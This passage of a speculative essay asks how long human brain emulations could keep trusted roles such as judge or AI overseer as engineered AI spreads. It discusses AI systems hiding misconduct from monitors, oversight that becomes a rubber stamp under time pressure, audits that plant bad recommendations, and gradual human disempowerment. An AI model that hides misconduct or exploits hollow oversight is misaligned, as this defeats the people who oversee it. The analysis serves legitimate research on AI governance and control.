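Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Emulations would qualify, and a good AI record would not make them redundant, because their monitoring would be partly responsible for that record. But living people would also qualify, and any monitor has to be competent. If AI systems became better at hiding misconduct and the emulations caught only 30 per cent of offenders, the expected penalty would fall to 9 per cent and misaligned variants would spread, even if every monitor were honest.

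### Office without power

An emulation could keep its job but lose most of its influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen to human politicians, who would still pass laws but would rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to companies that gave AI more authority. Oversight boards might survive but struggle to control the systems that carried out policy.

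*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win on efficiency, but their work does not reflect the values that people working alone would have brought to it, important work could drift away from what people want even while a human is still involved in all of it. The same could happen with teams that pair emulations with AI assistants.

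Suppose the law requires an emulated overseer to approve everything an AI system proposes, and the system makes 1,000 proposals an hour. At five times human speed, the overseer has 18 seconds of thinking time for each. If a competitor's overseer runs at the same speed but handles 10,000 proposals an hour, it has only 1.8 seconds for each, and the first company will want an overseer who is comfortable working at that pace. Both companies can obey the law this way with very little actual oversight.

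*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. It also questions why society could not deal with the problems as they emerged, and offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

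That may reassure the public, but it is bad for emulations. An emulation that only signs an AI's decisions adds no safety if the AI can be trusted to make them, and makes a dangerous arrangement look safe if it can't. In either case, an employer who wants safety is wasting $80 million a year.

A nominal office can still have value as a symbol. British ministers govern in the king's name, centuries after kings stopped choosing policy, and many people like the arrangement. Defendants might similarly prefer to hear a ruling from an emulated judge, at least until they learned that an engineered AI had written it. But a living human judge could read out the same ruling at a much lower cost.

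British kings resisted losing their power, though. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded. An emulated judge might resist less, because nobody would be taking its power by force. The AI's advice would be right so often that the judge would come to see reading the whole file as a waste of time.

The public might object even if the judge did not. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. In their model, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. A rumour that emulated judges were signing whatever AI produced could lead to strict limits on AI advice, or to the abolition of emulated judges, depending on whom the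 public blamed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt it would be enough, because companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but people can resist only if they can see that an office has become nominal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. An auditor could test a single office more directly by planting 100 bad recommendations among 10,000 genuine ones. The emulation would clearly be exercising judgement if it caught 90 of them, but not if it caught only two. A legislature could also limit the number of cases an emulation handled, or require it to reach a view before seeing the AI's. These measures would keep the office real, but they would slow the work down and give businesses more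 reason to take it elsewhere.

### Countries without the rule

Foreign competition would threaten reserved roles in business and AI oversight first, because that work is easier to move abroad. A developer can have a new AI system approved in another country, and two companies can agree to settle a dispute there. The work of criminal courts and legislatures is much harder to move, since a murder is usually tried where it happened and a parliament cannot relocate to avoid its own laws. Competition would affect these institutions mainly by making the whole country poorer and weaker than its rivals.

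How fast that would happen depends on how much the rule slows growth. As an illustration, suppose that two economies start at the same size and that a rule reserving roles for emulations makes one of them grow 5 per cent more slowly. It then completes 0.95 doublings for each doubling of its rival. After n of the rival's doublings, its size relative to the rival is

2^(0.95n) ÷ 2^n = 2^(−0.05n),

which is a half after 20 doublings and one thirty-second after 100. With a doubling every 15 years, it would take 300 years to fall to half the rival's size and 1,500 years to fall to a thirty-second. With a doubling every month, it would take 20 months and a little over eight years.

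But the rival may pay for its faster growth with disasters that emulations would have prevented. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of losing half its output during each doubling period. Losing half cancels one doubling, so the rival's expected growth, measured in doublings, is

1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95

per period. This is the same as the slower economy's growth if the rule prevents every such disaster. If the rule only reduces the chance to 2 per cent, the slower economy grows by an expected 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 doublings per period and falls behind. The rule pays for itself only if it prevents enough loss, and how much is enough depends on how bad the disasters are.

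| Output lost in a disaster | Cut in the chance of disaster, per doubling, that pays for the rule |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 33 percentage points |
| 50 per cent | 5 percentage points |
| 99 per cent | 0.75 percentage points |

To be worthwhile, a rule against ordinary frauds and bad investments would have to prevent a great many of them, but a rule that prevents collapse could be worthwhile even if collapse was unlikely.

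A cautious country with the same expected growth as its reckless rivals could still be outgrown by the lucky ones. A reckless economy has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 doublings without a disaster, and would then be twice the size of the cautious one. Its chance of getting through 100 doublings is only 0.6 per cent, but if there were 200 reckless economies with independent risks, about one would do so, and it would be 32 times the size of the cautious one. Disasters could also cross borders, in which case the cautious country would bear some of the losses it had given up growth to avoid.

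The 5 per cent slowdown is also much larger than the direct cost of a few emulations. Fifty emulations at $80 million each per year would cost $4 billion a year, about 1/7,500 of a $30 trillion economy. To slow growth by 5 per cent, the rule would have to delay many other decisions, for instance by making every new AI system wait months for an emulation's approval. A country could probably afford emulated judges in its highest court for a very long time.

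If growth became extremely fast, even small handicaps could matter. Shulman expects that with economies doubling every few weeks, a country that let emulations copy and delete themselves freely might soon dominate the others, which might then drop their own restrictions to keep up. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues more generally that a local power cannot protect a less productive kind of mind for long, because rivals that care only about productivity will outgrow that power. If the power foresees this, it may give up the protection before it is overtaken.

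Military competition would put particular pressure on the rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper. It suggests each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. One advantage is that a human officer can refuse an order to start a war. An adversary would probably not accept emulations as a substitute, because a government could fill every post with copies of an officer who had never refused an order in tests.

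### Emulations that stop being familiar

Emulations might also keep their jobs by becoming less human. Shulman describes several ways to make them more productive. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Other experiments could imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them better workers.

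Ordinary people would object to being deleted so often. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a perfectly competitive market, pay would fall until it only just covered the cost of computer hardware. If that cost is $400,000 a year and an altered emulation does 10 per cent more work on the same hardware, the price of a normal year's work will fall to about

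$400,000 ÷ 1.1 ≈ $364,000.

An unaltered emulation would then lose $36,000 a year and eventually have to change, live on savings or stop running.

A superorganism could be dangerous to other powers. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That prospect would horrify people who value their own lives, but a superorganism might regard the loss as routine because it could replace its dead members with new copies. A government would therefore be making a serious mistake if it relied on emulated leaders to fear death as humans do.

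Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates the advantages of shared values. *Shulman On Superorgs* points out that values are more unified within a creature's brain than across its family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Property rights, contracts and trade provide most of the same benefits more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, without being devoted to a superorganism. Similarly, an em could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson concludes that groups of ems with shared values might be somewhat larger than today's loyal groups, but would not take over civilisation.

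Hanson's argument about scale is persuasive, but it gives less reason to expect that emulations would stay familiar. Few people would calmly agree to die when their money ran out, and a market that selected emulations for that attitude would make them less like the people they came from. They might be as peaceful as Hanson expects but still hard to judge by human experience.

Emulations could also become strange by handing over parts of their own thinking. Bostrom imagines uploads that hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, put their thoughts into words and manage their lives. More efficient minds would gradually replace any upload that insisted on doing all this itself. The result might be a rich society with nobody conscious in it. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds remain conscious but do only tedious work, with no time for jokes, friendship or music. Bostrom predicts neither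 outcome, but argues that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will avoid them.

Hanson thinks the complexity of the brain would limit such changes. Ems would probably not lose any major human ability entirely, though they might lose some of their interest in art, sex or raising children. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* adds that most useful changes would probably be small ones that made ems better at existing jobs, so minds and jobs would adapt to each other gradually.

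Small changes are reassuring one at a time, but they add up. Suppose that an operator makes one improvement a year, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of weakening the emulation's honesty in a way that testers miss. After 100 improvements, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent.

However, Shulman and Hanson both describe economies in which emulations do most of the work. If engineered AI is far cheaper, the only jobs left for emulations may be positions of trust, where employers pay for resemblance to a known person. An alteration that made an emulated judge 10 per cent faster could then make it much less valuable. Competition would favour leaving emulations unaltered, as long as buyers could reliably tell which ones had been altered. If they couldn't, it would favour emulations that only seemed unaltered. Bostrom suggests that future auditing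 firms might verify a mind's qualities by inspecting it directly.

Alteration is therefore a smaller threat to a few expensive judges than to billions of cheap workers. The judges would be more likely to become unfamiliar by handing over their thinking to AI systems, which requires no changes to the brain. An emulated judge who asks an AI system to summarise the evidence, and later to suggest a ruling, has already begun the handover that Bostrom describes.

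### Why older technologies survive

New technologies often fail to eliminate old ones. People still walk despite having cars, build with wood despite having steel, and buy paper books despite having screens. Hanson argues that an old technology lasts longer when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses, relative to its average advantage. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects emulations to remain competitive with other software in many jobs for a long time.

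The argument depends on the size of AI's average advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that engineered AI is on average 100 times better value than an emulation, and that this ratio varies between jobs along a bell curve in which one standard deviation is a factor of ten. An emulation would then be better value in the 2.3 per cent of jobs where the AI's advantage is more than two standard deviations below average. If the average advantage grew to a factor of 1,000, that share would fall to 0.13 per cent, or about one job in 740. Variation between jobs can therefore preserve a few jobs for emulations, but not most of them if AI keeps getting cheaper.

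Horses may be a better guide than paper books to how long emulations' advantages would last. As Mohseni notes, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people want a horse for its own sake, and emulations might last longest where people value a humanlike mind in the same way.

Hanson's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* also observes that shared languages, laws and governments are some of the longest-lasting things people make, because everyone has to change them together. Emulations are so similar to people that they could fill existing human roles with little reorganisation. If they had arrived first, as Hanson expected, courts and companies might have kept their human structure and passed it on to later kinds of AI.

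Engineered AI has arrived before emulated minds. By the time anyone emulates a human judge, courts may have spent decades adapting to AI tools, and living humans will hold the roles that still require a human. The durability of institutions would then protect those humans from competition by newly arrived emulations.

Hanson also expects the most durable parts of the human mind to be deeply rooted features that people share with most mammals, that support social interaction, or that embody standards everyone uses. An emulation might therefore still make conversation and feel embarrassed long after losing interest in music or children.

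This would help emulations keep people's trust, but they would not necessarily stay trustworthy. Concern for what colleagues think might well survive, because it supports social interaction. Refusing to cheat an employer who will never find out matters much less for getting along with others, and competition could weaken it without changing how the emulation behaves around other people. People would then still feel they knew the emulation, even though it had lost the honesty that made it worth hiring.

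### Locking in a privilege

A legal privilege could last if nobody was free to compete with its holders. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make this possible. Past governments have fallen to foreign powers, lost their direction when leaders died, changed with new technology, or faced rebellions that their own soldiers joined. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An institution would avoid most of these dangers if it had no foreign rivals and was run by AI that did not age and could not be bribed. It could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its stability to centuries.

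If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution, they could require its judges to be emulations. Bostrom also thinks that only a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-maker at the highest level, could permanently protect less productive minds. The singleton could be a democratic world government, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom would rather it tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that still enjoy life than ban more efficient minds, so that people could keep using specialised modules where they brought the greatest benefit.

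There would be good reasons to want some stability. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If a country now has one such upheaval a century and events sped up a hundredfold, someone who lived to 80 would face about 80 of them. This is a reason to protect everyone's life and property, but that protection does not require emulated judges.

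The founders of such an institution might favour emulations because they expect to become emulations, or because they want copies of themselves to interpret its rules. Either motive would protect the founders' own copies but not emulations in general. They might instead want to protect minds they believe are conscious, but then they would have no reason to exclude a conscious engineered AI.

Emulations could also try to bargain for protection. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance. Less productive minds could then join a coalition while it still needed members, and it could not abandon them after it had won. Mohseni similarly finds that commitments work best if people make them before the balance of power shifts. But in Mohseni's model, a group has bargaining power only if it supplies something that others cannot get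 elsewhere. If several equally good clans could provide judges, they would undercut one another until none gained anything. Governments may also settle the rules for advanced AI before any emulation exists to bargain over them.

Using AI to enforce the privilege would also weaken the case for it. Mohseni argues that a binding institution only moves the question of trust to whoever enforces it. If people trust an AI system to guard their constitution for a thousand years, they can hardly say that AI is too unreliable to judge a contract dispute. They could still reserve the courts for emulations because defendants preferred humanlike judges, but not because emulations were safer. Emulations could enforce the rule themselves, but they would then be guarding their own jobs, with nobody strong enough to overrule them.

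### Which advantages last longest

The ranking below goes from the most durable advantage to the least. It assumes that emulations have gained each one, and its time estimates are rough judgements.

| Advantage | How long it might last if the economy doubles every 15 years | What would end it | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection of life and property | centuries | war, or a government with no reason to respect it | political upheavals |
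| Reserved seats in criminal courts and legislatures | many decades, perhaps centuries | loss of public support, or AI making the real decisions | generations of voters |
| Public preference for humanlike minds | several decades | familiarity with good AI decision-makers | generations of voters |
| The known character of the original | a few decades | drift, alteration or an unfamiliar way of life | the emulation's experienced time |
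| Familiar failure modes | years to a few decades | a long and varied record for engineered AI | the number of cases AI handles |
| Reserved roles in business and AI oversight | years | competitors that manage without them | ease of moving, then doublings |

Legal protection is the advantage most likely to last, because a country does not fall far behind its rivals by letting emulations keep their savings and forbidding anyone to delete an emulation. Hanson expects emulations to treat humans somewhat as people now treat retirees, who are rarely killed or robbed even though they no longer work. Engineered AI and its owners might treat emulations the same way. This protection would keep emulations alive but would not give them work.

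Emulations would keep their advantages longer in courts and legislatures than in business, because the work there is hard to move and people care who does it. But an emulation could keep its position and still lose influence. Bostrom distinguishes between being outcompeted to extinction and surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's resources. An emulated court that still heard 1,000 cases a year would have lost most of its importance if AI arbitrators were settling a million.

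Public preference for emulations could outlast the evidence for it, because many people keep the attitudes they grew up with. The original's character would fade sooner in an emulation that ran continuously at five times human speed, since it would live through fifty years in every ten. An emulation that worked only 50 hours a year would stay close to its original for much longer. Familiar failure modes are an even less durable advantage, because engineered AI handles so many cases that people will soon know its common failures well, though perhaps not its rare and catastrophic ones.

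Very rapid growth would shorten most of these periods, but not all by the same amount. Voters would still take decades to grow up and change their minds, while foreign competition could become overwhelming between one election and the next. With a doubling every 15 years, a rule that slowed growth by 5 per cent would leave an economy about 1 per cent smaller, relative to its rival, after a four-year term. With a doubling every month, the same term would contain 48 doublings, and the economy would end it at

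2^(−0.05 × 48) ≈ 0.19,

or less than a fifth of its rival's size.
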